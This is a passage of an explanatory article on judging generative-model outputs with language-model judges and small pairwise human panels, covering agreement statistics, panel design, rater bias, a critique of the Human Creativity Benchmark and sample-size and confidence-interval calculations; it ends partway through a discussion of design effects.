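# Evaluating generative outputs with language-model judges and small pairwise human panels when no standard metric exists

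## What can be measured when a task has no standard metric?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, video or other material in response to a request, called a prompt. Software can check some outputs automatically, such as a sum, which has one answer, or computer code, which either passes its tests or fails them. A request for a story, a logo, a summary or diet advice has many acceptable answers and no accepted score, so people who build or study these models rely on judgement. They show the outputs to a small panel of people, or they instruct a second language model to pick the better output or rate each one. Researchers call this use of a model "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the model that does the judging is a model judge.

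Suppose a company has an old and a new version of a story-writing model and can release only one. It sends both the same 100 prompts and gets 100 pairs of stories. Evaluators call each version a system and each prompt with its two stories an item. If readers prefer the new version's story in 60 of the 100 pairs, the new version has a win rate of 60%. The meaning of that win rate depends on who the readers were, what question they answered, and whether they would choose the same way again.

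### Why there is no answer key

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which presents 2,480 story pairs assembled from readers' preferences on Reddit, states that stories "lack ground truths". *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difficulty to the prompt. A French sentence limits what a good English translation can contain, but the opening of a story is short compared with the text that follows and hardly limits it.

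The older automatic scores depend on good outputs sharing much of their wording with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, developed for summarisation in 2004, in its basic form counts how many of the reference's words and sequences occur in the output. Suppose the reference story opens with "The lighthouse keeper had not spoken to anyone in nine years." One system writes "The lighthouse keeper had not eaten anyone in nine years." Nine of its ten words occur in the reference, so its single-word overlap is 90%. Another writes "Nobody had heard Tomas speak since the winter the ferry stopped." Only "had" and one "the" match, which is 2 words out of 11, or 18%. The second opening serves the same purpose as the reference but gets a fifth of the first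 one's score.

More references would help a little. An evaluator can list most of the acceptable wordings of a short factual answer, although *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) notes that overlap scores fail even there when a correct paraphrase is missing from the list. Nobody can list every good story, and scores such as BERTScore, which compare meaning instead of wording, don't solve this problem, because a good story with a different plot doesn't mean the same thing as the reference. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier evidence that BLEU and ROUGE correlate weakly with human judgement, especially on tasks that call for creativity and diversity.

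Other scores use no reference and measure some property of the text itself. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared seven of them with readers' ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by five language models. The scores included perplexity, which measures how improbable the words are under a language model, and the Creativity Index, which measures how much of the wording does not already occur on the web. Most correlations with the readers' ratings lay between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with ratings of creativity. The highest correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and the impression of rich detail. Each story had only about 2.2 ratings, and noisy ratings pull correlations towards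 zero, so the true relations may be somewhat stronger, though 0.07 would stay small under any plausible correction.

MAUVE, the score that Pillutla and colleagues developed, estimates how much a large set of outputs differs overall from a large set of human texts. It can reveal that a model repeats itself or never writes certain kinds of text. It cannot be used to determine which of two stories is better, and a version of the model that wrote better than the human sample could score lower because its outputs differ from that sample.

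### Panels, model judges and the forms of a judgement

Without a standard metric, the remaining options are a human panel and a model judge. A panel is a group of people, usually three to ten, called raters, who all judge the same set of outputs. Panels are slow and expensive, and their members disagree. A model judge is cheap and can work through thousands of items overnight, but someone has to establish that its verdicts track the quality in question, normally by comparing them with a panel's.

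Either a model or a human judge can compare outputs in pairs or score them one at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better, with or without the option of a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one output and grades it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two. Comparing *n* systems pairwise requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairings, which is one for two systems but 45 for ten. The work of pointwise scoring grows only in proportion to the number of systems, but grades can miss small differences that a direct comparison would show, and they are likely to shift when a different model does the grading. The company with two versions has only one pair to compare, so pairwise comparison is the natural choice.

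An evaluator can turn grades into choices by picking the output with the higher grade. This doesn't work when a judge gives both outputs the same grade, which happens often on a five-point scale. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used both converted grades and direct choices on pairs of creative texts. Seven reward models, which are trained to output a single number for quality, scored each text separately, while 14 general language models compared the two texts and picked one.

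A rubric, a written list of criteria, can go with either form. Szymanski and colleagues had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers from language models, each group in its own field. The experts chose the better answer overall, then answered narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate, clearer, or better suited to the individual client. Unlike a single overall choice, separate questions can show that one answer was clearer but less accurate than the other.

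Creative-writing research uses grades and pairwise preferences together. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared texts that models wrote from a complete set of instructions with texts they wrote from the same instructions given in instalments. Three raters each graded both texts in 50 pairs from 1 to 5 on five qualities, which gave 300 grades for most qualities. In a separate study, raters compared 30 pairs on a five-level preference scale. In both studies, the texts were in random order and the raters did not know which was which. Only the grades can be used to check whether raters agree, because just one rater saw each pair in the pairwise study.

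A model judge needs a written prompt that contains a role, the criteria, the permitted verdicts, the required format and the material to be judged. The table compares a pairwise prompt for chatbot answers with a pointwise prompt for stories.

| Part of the prompt | Zheng and colleagues, pairwise | Tutone and colleagues, pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Impartial judge | Objective text evaluator |
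| Criteria | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | The definition of one quality, such as surprise |
| Verdict | First answer, second answer or tie | A whole number from 1 to 5, with a description of each grade |
| Explanation | A short comparison before the verdict | At most 30 words after the grade, with a short excerpt as evidence |
| Cautions | Ignore order, length and the assistants' names | Use only the definition; give 3 if the text is too short or ambiguous |
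| Material | The user's question and both answers | The story alone |

Small choices in such a prompt can affect the judgment. A language model writes from left to right, so its explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first. The story prompt also has no slot for the writing prompt that the story answers. Without it, a judge cannot assess usefulness, one of the eleven qualities that Tutone and colleagues asked about, because usefulness is defined as fit to the original request.

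The question put to the judge can also vary. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), the pairwise prompt describes what Reddit users tend to upvote and tells the judge that the experiment tests how well it predicts their preferences, so the question is about a particular audience. In the same study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet also graded stories for craft, using a standard creative-writing rubric. A story could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

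### Where the two methods come from

Pairwise comparisons can measure a quality such as excellence in handwriting without anyone having to define it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave the method a mathematical basis in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He observed that the same person, shown the same two handwriting specimens on two occasions, may prefer a different one each time, and he used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are in perceived excellence. They are far apart if the observer almost always prefers one, and at the same point if the choices split evenly. In the simplest version of the law, the distance is 1.414 times the value on the normal curve that corresponds to the share of wins. A specimen that wins 76% of its comparisons has a normal-curve value of about 0.71, so it lies 1.0 units above its rival, where one unit is the typical fluctuation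 in how good a single specimen seems.

The law first applied to one observer who makes many repeated choices. Thurstone thought it safe to extend it to a group, provided the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the specimens. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found such a split in 1952. They published a related model, now the usual one for ranking language models. It gives each competitor a single strength and uses two competitors' strengths to calculate the chance that one beats the other. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalled that the interest came from taste tests, where "no natural measuring scale is available" and a taster's palate tires after too many samples at once.

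In one example from the 1952 work, two tasters tried roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each taster compared each pair of diets five times, so each diet took part in ten comparisons per taster. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with the first taster and seven with the second. Neither taster had a mild preference, but their pooled results suggest one for the second diet, because the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons. Pooling averaged the choices of two people who wanted different things, and this can also happen when a win rate is calculated from a panel of story readers.

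Language models came into use as judges in the spring of 2023. On 29 March, Liu and colleagues posted G-Eval, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade texts without reference texts. The next day, the Vicuna Team (2023) announced a new chatbot and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, an evaluation the team called "fun and non-scientific". Later that year, Zheng and colleagues reported in a systematic study that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other.

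### Repeatable and wrong

High agreement does not show what the judge has measured. Measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and political science, distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel judgements give the same result, and validity is the extent to which a judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using model judges, asks whether the scores can be read as statements about a concept defined beforehand, such as "a story that readers of this magazine would finish".

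Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, linked reliability and validity to different kinds of error. Random error, which shifts verdicts in varying directions, lowers reliability, while systematic error, or bias, shifts them in the same direction every time and lowers validity. Averaging many verdicts from the same judge reduces random error but not bias.

The story study by Tutone and colleagues shows that a model judge can be repeatable without being useful. Its judge, Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, gave all 100 machine-written stories the top grade of 5 for creativity, and the researchers ran the whole grading three times. Human readers gave the same stories an average of 3.27. A judge that always returns 5 is perfectly repeatable, but it can't help a company choose between two versions because both get full marks. The judge was also biased.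 It graded the machine-written stories higher than the human-written ones on all eleven qualities, while readers found a clear difference on two. A result from one 2024 model is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but repeating the same test could not reveal this kind of fault.

A judge that never changes its verdict is consistent but measures nothing, so a better test is to edit the material and check whether the verdict changes when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on scientific claims edited in two ways. Some edits altered only the style, and a valid judge should keep its verdict. Others made the claim go further beyond its evidence, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins, and a valid judge should change its verdict. With the judges set to comparable levels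 of steadiness, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. Human annotators decided which edits were harmful, which would be harder with stories because raters would first have to agree that an edit had made the story worse.

Human judgments need the same scrutiny. Chehbouni and colleagues examined SummEval, a set of summaries with human grades that many researchers use to test model judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and graded fluency, defined as the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5. Later work gave model judges other definitions, or none, and had them either grade from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or choose between two summaries. When such a judge correlates poorly with the human grades, it may be because the people and the model were given different tasks.

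### Agreement, with and without luck

The simplest way to compare two judges is the agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. For two groups of judges, Zheng and colleagues defined it as the chance that two judges, one drawn at random from each group, agree on a random item. Two judges who guess will agree 50% of the time when there are two options, and 33% when a tie is a third option and all three are equally likely. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore poor with two options and considerably better with three.

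Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave each answer at its usual rate but without looking at the items. Suppose a panel's majority and a model judge agree on 85 of 100 story pairs, and each picks the left-hand story half the time. By chance, they would both pick left in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both pick right in another 25%, so the expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means the observed agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

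Kappa depends on how the verdicts are labeled. Suppose the new version of the story model is much stronger, and both judges prefer it in 90% of pairs. If the evaluator records each verdict as "new" or "old", the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. If the evaluator records "left" or "right" and the order was random, the labels are evenly split, the expected agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.70. The lower kappa shows how well the judges agree on the few pairs where the old version did better, while the higher one shows how well they agree on the pairs as a whole. A report should therefore give the labels and the raw agreement rate alongside kappa. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight model judges, likewise uses kappa together with plain accuracy.

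Kappa in this form compares two judges who have both judged every item. Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance agreement to any number of judges, allows for missing judgements, and can count a disagreement between grades 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

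## How is a small pairwise panel of people run?

The value of a panel's verdicts depends on choices evaluators make before the verdicts are in and they can calculate agreement. Most of these choices take little effort to make well, but evaluators can correct hardly any of them afterwards.

### Setting up the comparisons

The evaluator first writes down the decision that the panel has to settle. The company with two versions of a story model could decide to release the new version if readers prefer its stories, and to keep the old one if they don't or if the result is too close to call. This rule implies that the panel should consist of readers, not editors, and compare only those two versions. It also sets in advance what happens after a near-tie, when the people who built the new version will be most inclined to see a win.

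Raters should resemble the people whose judgement matters to the decision. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) had raters judge work from their own trade, so web designers judged web pages and video editors judged videos. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a training method for language models, had five doctoral students in computer science judge video scripts. Students are easier to recruit than directors, but they may not prefer the script that a director would film. Panel size also matters, because one person with unusual taste casts a fifth of the votes in a panel of five. Springboards' *Creativity Benchmark*, a test of 16 models on advertising ideas, spread 11,012 comparisons over 678 advertising professionals, or about 16 each.

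The evaluator then picks the prompts without looking at the outputs, because anyone who browses the stories first will be drawn to the striking ones. Tian and colleagues used a fixed computer rule to select 20 source videos for each of three video types, and one request per video, without using scores or earlier comparisons. The company could number the requests its users sent last month and draw 60 at random.

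Raters should not know which system produced which output, so the evaluator removes names and anything else that identifies it. Some people favour whatever is on the left, so the evaluator also controls which side each output appears on. Hopkins and colleagues randomised the positions, which works well over thousands of comparisons but less well for one person's short list. If a computer picks the sides at random for each of 12 pairs, the new version will be on the same side at least nine times in about 15% of lists. Tian and colleagues avoided this by balancing the order for each rater. Each student read 12 pairs for each video type, and the new method's script came first in six and second in six.

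There are several ways to handle a rater who sees no difference. Hopkins and colleagues forced a choice, which makes indifferent raters pick more or less at random and pulls the win rate towards 50%. Tian and colleagues allowed ties but told raters to use them only when they could not distinguish the scripts' overall quality, so that raters would not use ties to avoid hard choices. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests nine AI systems that make videos by writing code, added a fourth answer, "both bad". Where people rejected both videos, model judges still gave them an average of 3.81 out of 5, the same as the videos in other pairs. A win rate does not show when neither version is fit for release, so the company needs this option if it might decide to release nothing.

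The evaluator also has to choose between asking one overall question and asking several narrower ones. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which applies lessons from the history of machine translation to language models, warns that an output can win an overall comparison while being worse in some respects. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much each kind of error affected an overall grade. Crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and other crowdworkers graded the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the grade most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

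An overall question therefore suits the company's decision about stories, but anyone who cares about accuracy needs a separate question about it. Asking the overall question first is sensible because the narrower ones could otherwise influence the answer.

### Criteria change once raters see outputs

Raters may not know what they want until they have read some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who had experience building products on language models use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks. Participants marked outputs good or bad; the outputs were lists of well-known people, companies and other entities that a model had found in 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and these five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first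 rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the lists varied, they wanted to accept lists made up mostly of proper nouns.

The researchers called this criteria drift. It doesn't always show in the verdicts. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

A participant in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of a tool for scoring texts, said that without a rubric, or with one that somebody else wrote in advance, "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays". Harshness matters less in pairwise work because the same rater judges both outputs at the same time. But a rater who notices at the fifteenth pair that one version ends every story with a reconciliation will judge the remaining pairs by a different standard.

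Seeing two outputs side by side makes discovering new criteria more likely. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) used this deliberately, drawing new criteria from comparisons between responses while a model was in training. These included whether a response backed its details with evidence and whether it listed too much, which the original human-written rubrics had tended to leave out.

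A pilot lets most of the drift in raters' criteria happen before the verdicts count. A few raters judge perhaps 20 pairs and write down their reasons. The evaluator compares the reasons, rewrites the question where raters understood it differently, then finalizes the wording and discards the pilot verdicts. A participant in Shankar's study who had skipped this step regretted it: "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first." The pilot should use outputs from the systems under test, because raters adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, but its prompts should not appear in the real comparison.

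The pilot also tests the written instructions. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024) identifies eight types of defect in such instructions, including failure to consider the privacy of people whose posts the raters will read.

Higher agreement does not reliably show that the rewriting has worked. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying model judges' rubrics without any human verdicts made the judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

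Shankar and colleagues doubted that criteria ever settle completely, since a changed model produces different outputs, so the next version of the story model will need its own pilot. If raters discover an important criterion halfway through the real comparison, the safest remedy is to judge everything again.

### Collecting and counting the verdicts

After the pilot, raters work alone. If they discuss a pair before voting, their votes are not independent, and the evaluator can learn little from their agreement.

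Asking raters for a short written reason for each choice is worth the extra time. The reasons can reveal that a rater answered a different question from the one on the screen, and they show the developer what to fix. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derived rubrics from experts' comments on texts and found that the refined rubrics captured finer-grained concerns than the initial ones. Overall agreement with a reference rubric improved in four of six fields, though some of the refined rubrics also included unnecessary criteria. Reasons are limited as evidence because people do not always know what influenced their choices.

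Raters should see some pairs a second time, well after the first and with the sides swapped. If a rater picks the left-hand output both times, position may have decided the choice. Repeats also provide a baseline for disagreement between people. If raters contradict themselves on 20% of repeated pairs, two people with identical taste who are equally inconsistent would also disagree with each other on about 20% of pairs. If two raters actually disagree on 35%, a real difference in taste would account for roughly the other 15 percentage points.

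A few pairs with an obvious answer can show whether raters are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues included outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters rated these below the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time.

The evaluator should write down the rule for turning verdicts into a result before seeing any of them. In the panel run by Tian and colleagues, at least two of three raters preferred the new method's script in 38 of 60 pairs and the older method's in 13. The other nine pairs were ties or had no majority. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives 42.5 out of 60, or 70.8%, which is what the researchers reported. Leaving them out gives 38 of 51, or 74.5%, and counting only clear wins gives 38 of 60, or 63.3%. All three rules are defensible, so an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the verdicts can change the result by up to 11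 percentage points.

Readers can't check how a panel was run if the report leaves out the details. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human evaluations in 41 papers from a 2019 conference on language technology. The papers omitted the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments and the number of raters for 28%. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) recommends publishing the exact questions and instructions, the order in which outputs appeared and the kind of people who took part. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) adds to this list an estimate of the expected effect, a significance test and an analysis of the ratings' quality.

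### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Hopkins and colleagues applied much of this protocol to five kinds of professional design: landing pages (where a website's visitors arrive), desktop apps, ad images, brand images and product videos. In each domain, four models worked through three phases of a project. In ideation, a designer looks for a direction. In mockup, the designer turns that direction into a concrete design, and in refinement makes only targeted edits.

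The plan called for five professionals per domain and six prompts per phase. For each prompt, a rater compared the four outputs in all six possible pairs and picked the one they preferred from each pair, without a rubric. The outputs were labeled with codenames and shown in random positions. The rater then graded all four from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. Raters saw a ranking of the outputs between the two tasks, so they may have adjusted their grades to match it.

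The counts published by Hopkins and colleagues do not match. Their abstract lists about 15,000 judgements. The text lists 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 grades and 3,675 comments from 28 raters, but the data files contain 3,174 pairwise choices. The fractions in the results tables fit a total of 495 rankings, each by one rater for one prompt. That many rankings would produce 5,940 grades, as in the text, but only 2,970 pairwise choices. They probably counted each choice twice in the text, once for each model in the pair, so 2,970 is the figure to use with the published results.

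The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares how several raters rank the same outputs and runs from 0 to 1. W is based on the total of the ranks each output received. If five raters all put four outputs in the order A, B, C, D, the totals are 5, 10, 15 and 20, which is as far apart as they can be. The more the raters differ, the closer all four totals come to their mean of 12.5.

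W = (sum of squared distances of the totals from their mean) / (the same sum under perfect agreement)

Suppose three raters choose the order A, B, C, D, a fourth chooses B, A, D, C and a fifth chooses C, D, A, B. The rank totals are 8, 11, 14 and 17. Their squared distances from their mean of 12.5 add up to 45, compared with 125 under perfect agreement, so W is 45/125 = 0.36. Five raters who rank at random get a W of 0.2 on average, so 0.36 shows less agreement than it seems to. The average correlation between two raters' rankings is easier to interpret because it averages 0 for random rankings. With five raters it equals (5W − 1)/4, which is 0.20 in this example.

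The table applies the same conversion to two domains, assuming that each published W is an average over prompts with five raters each.

| Phase | Ad images: W | Ad images: average correlation | Landing pages: W | Landing pages: average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.333 | 0.17 |

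Raters agreed more about ad images as the work neared completion and they turned to things they could check, such as typography, which rose from 3% of the themes in their comments during ideation to about 34% during refinement. Their agreement about landing pages fell sharply after ideation and recovered only slightly. By refinement, all four models produced acceptable pages, with average grades of about 3.9 to 4.4, and raters increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

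### Taste or error?

Hopkins and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is taste rather than measurement error. Professionals tended to agree about faults such as unreadable text, and they agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. When the outputs were competent, the professionals chose by style. One rater found an ad image "editorial and stylish" while another thought it looked cheap, and the image's grades for visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. Both raters may be right about what they and their clients want. A majority vote would then hide from developers where a model should meet a common standard and where it should let the user guide the output.

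The evidence fits this account but does not establish it. Agreement would also fall if the four landing pages had become about equally good, because raters would then be choosing almost at random. Showing raters the same pair more than once could distinguish these explanations, since a rater with firm taste would pick the same page again, while an indifferent one often wouldn't. The study reports no repeats, but Bradley and Terry's pork tasters did provide such evidence by making every comparison five times. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since they work at Contra, a network of freelance professionals that connects its members with AI teams "training models to understand taste".

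The benchmark's rankings are less secure than its account of disagreement. For each domain and phase, the researchers ran a Friedman test, which ranks the four models within each set of grades and estimates the probability (the p-value) of differences at least this large if the models were equally good. In six of the 15 combinations of domain and phase, one or two models had the highest score, but the p-value was above the customary limit of 0.05.

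| Domain and phase | Leading model | First places | Friedman p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop apps, mockup | Claude 4.6 | 14 of 35 | 0.32 |
| Desktop apps, refinement | GPT 5.3 | 14 of 35 | 0.11 |
| Landing pages, mockup | Gemini 3.1 | 14 of 30 | 0.37 |
| Landing pages, refinement | Claude 4.6 | 9 of 30 | 0.47 |
| Product videos, mockup | Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0 | 12 of 36 each | 0.54 |
| Product videos, refinement | Grok Imagine | 13 of 36 | 0.14 |

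Hopkins and colleagues label the figures behind the third column "win rates", but the figures add up to 1 within each phase, so they are almost certainly shares of first places. Four equally good models would each come first in about a quarter of rankings. Claude's 9 of 30 in landing-page refinement is barely more than the 7.5 expected by chance, yet Hopkins and colleagues describe Claude as reclaiming the lead.

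The Friedman test used the grades, while the leads come from the pairwise choices, so a high p-value does not refute a lead. But a simple chi-square test on the first places gives similar results. Only Gemini's lead in landing-page mockups is larger than chance would usually produce, and the test treats 30 rankings by about five people as if 30 people had made them. The researchers acknowledge that having few participants limits the statistical significance of their results.

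Which model leads can also depend on how one counts the results. In the ideation phase for brand images, Gemini 3 Image came first in 16 of 42 rankings, more than any other model, but won only 49% of its pairwise comparisons. GPT Image 1.5 came first 14 times and won 63%. Evidently, some raters liked Gemini's images best and others ranked them near the bottom. An agency that wants one striking idea might prefer Gemini, while one that wants to avoid bad results would choose GPT Image.

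### A leaner panel

Tian and colleagues got a clearer answer from far fewer judgements, mainly because their question was narrower. They asked only whether revising the scoring criteria during a model's training produced better video scripts than keeping the criteria fixed. Each of the five students read 36 pairs of scripts, which gave three ratings for each of the 60 pairs, and all 180 ratings compare the same two systems. The 2,970 choices in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* are split among six pairings of models in each of 15 combinations of domain and phase, an average of 33 choices per pairing in each combination. Those 33 choices come from only about six prompts, compared with 60 for the students' ratings, so one odd prompt can affect the result considerably.

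The students' votes had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, meaning that they disagreed 29% as often as chance would predict. In the benchmark, 52 of the 60 published alphas are below 0.4. These figures are not directly comparable, because Hopkins and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each model's grades, which makes alpha low whenever a model's outputs are about equally good, even if raters give similar grades.

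The small design has weaknesses. With 60 pairs, the 95% interval around the 70.8% score runs from 60.0% to 80.8%, which is enough to show that the new method is better but not by how much. All the scripts came from one of the four training runs, and 180 ratings were too few to include repeated pairs. High agreement among five students in the same field might also reflect a taste that the people who would film or watch the videos don't share.

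### What sways human raters

Panel members can also share a bias, which neither more raters nor better agreement will expose. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone causes such a bias. They gave models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, in complex or simple language, and collected 1,500 outputs. Crowdworkers looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

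The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the writing was assertive. When the writing was cautious, they reported more factual errors than in ordinary outputs, although the researchers found fewer.

Assertiveness correlated with the grades for overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These correlations do not show that tone raised the grades, since a good answer may also strike people as more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, because it shows that crowdworkers missed real errors. The experiment used crowdworkers and models from 2023, and the researchers suggest that trained raters might do better.

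Practice alone may not be enough to train raters. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another. In one case they rated an answer mostly positively because it was long and seemed to reflect effort, and paid less attention to whether it was correct.

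Separate questions do not fully solve this, because a rater's general impression of a text affects the answers. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an output written for a different prompt, the raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have expected errors in a text they had already decided was bad. A company that offers diet advice should therefore have someone look up the claims in each answer, preferably someone who does not vote on which answer is better.

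## How many comparisons and raters make a panel's result trustworthy?

Luck affects the result of even a well-run panel, because other prompts or readers would have given a different count of wins. Suppose the company collects 60 pairs of stories, each for a different prompt and judged by a different reader, and the new version wins 36 (60%). If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur in about 15% of such panels.

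### What 36 wins out of 60 can show

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true win rate, which is the share the new version would win over an unlimited supply of similar prompts and readers. A good method for 95% intervals produces a range that contains the true rate about 95 times in 100. The textbook method, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 48% to 72%. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of it. For an observed rate *p*, *n* comparisons and *z* = 1.96:

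centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 60, the centre is 0.594 and the half-width 0.120, so the interval runs from 47% to 71%.

The choice of method matters more when the panel is smaller or the result more lopsided. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 cases and a rate of 88%, where the Wald interval runs from 76% to almost 100% and the Wilson interval from 72% to 96%. If a system won all 12 of its comparisons, the Wald interval would shrink to exactly 100%, as if no doubt remained, while the Wilson interval would run from 76% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) therefore advises against intervals of the Wald type for small tests. (The CLT is the central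 limit theorem, on which they rest.)

The interval around 36 wins includes 50%, so the result is inconclusive, and under the company's rule the old version stays. One version may still be better than the other. Lee (2026) argues in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that inconclusive human evaluations often result from too few judgements. With 60 comparisons, the new version needs at least 38 wins for the Wilson interval to exclude 50%. A version with a true win rate of 60% would get that many in only about a third of panels.

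The chance of detecting a real difference is called power, and evaluators usually plan for 80% or 90%. For a true win rate *p*, 80% power takes about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power; for 90% power it becomes 1.28. If *p* is 0.6, the expression in square brackets is about 13.9, and its square is about 194.

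| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 80% | 20 | 25 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. These numbers count only decisive votes, so if raters call a tie in a fifth of pairs, the company needs about 243 pairs to get 194 decisive votes.

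Small leads are common. Lee examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% were within ten percentage points of an even split. The share was 14.2% in a dataset of votes on images and 41% in one on computer code. The median lead in the Arena data was 32 points, which takes only about 26 votes to detect, but Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Two successive versions of the same product are more likely to be close.

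Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the lead and, from it, the number of votes needed. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the test needs about 731 votes. But the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 69%. At 69%, about 70 votes would be enough, and at 50%, no number would be, so the pilot barely narrows down how many votes the test needs. The company would do better to plan for the smallest lead that would justify a release. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes 783 comparisons, which the company doesn't need if a lead that small wouldn't be worth switching for.

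The decision also determines which end of the interval matters. If the new version were much cheaper to run, the company might release it as long as the interval excluded a clear preference for the old version, such as a true win rate below 45% for the new one. The lower end is 47%, so 36 wins out of 60 would be enough.

### Five raters and 300 votes

A company that has found five good readers will want each of them to judge all 60 pairs, which produces 300 votes. Suppose 180 of those votes, again 60%, favour the new version. If the votes were independent, the interval would run from 54% to 65%, and the company could release the new version with some confidence.

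Votes on the same pair are not independent, because all five raters read the same two stories. If the new version wrote a dull story for one prompt, most of them will vote against it. The within-pair correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if one rater's vote gives no information about another's vote on the same pair, and 1 if raters always agree. At a win rate of 60%, a correlation of 0.4 means that two raters agree on about 71% of pairs, compared with 52% by chance.

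The design effect converts this correlation into a loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (raters per pair − 1) × correlation

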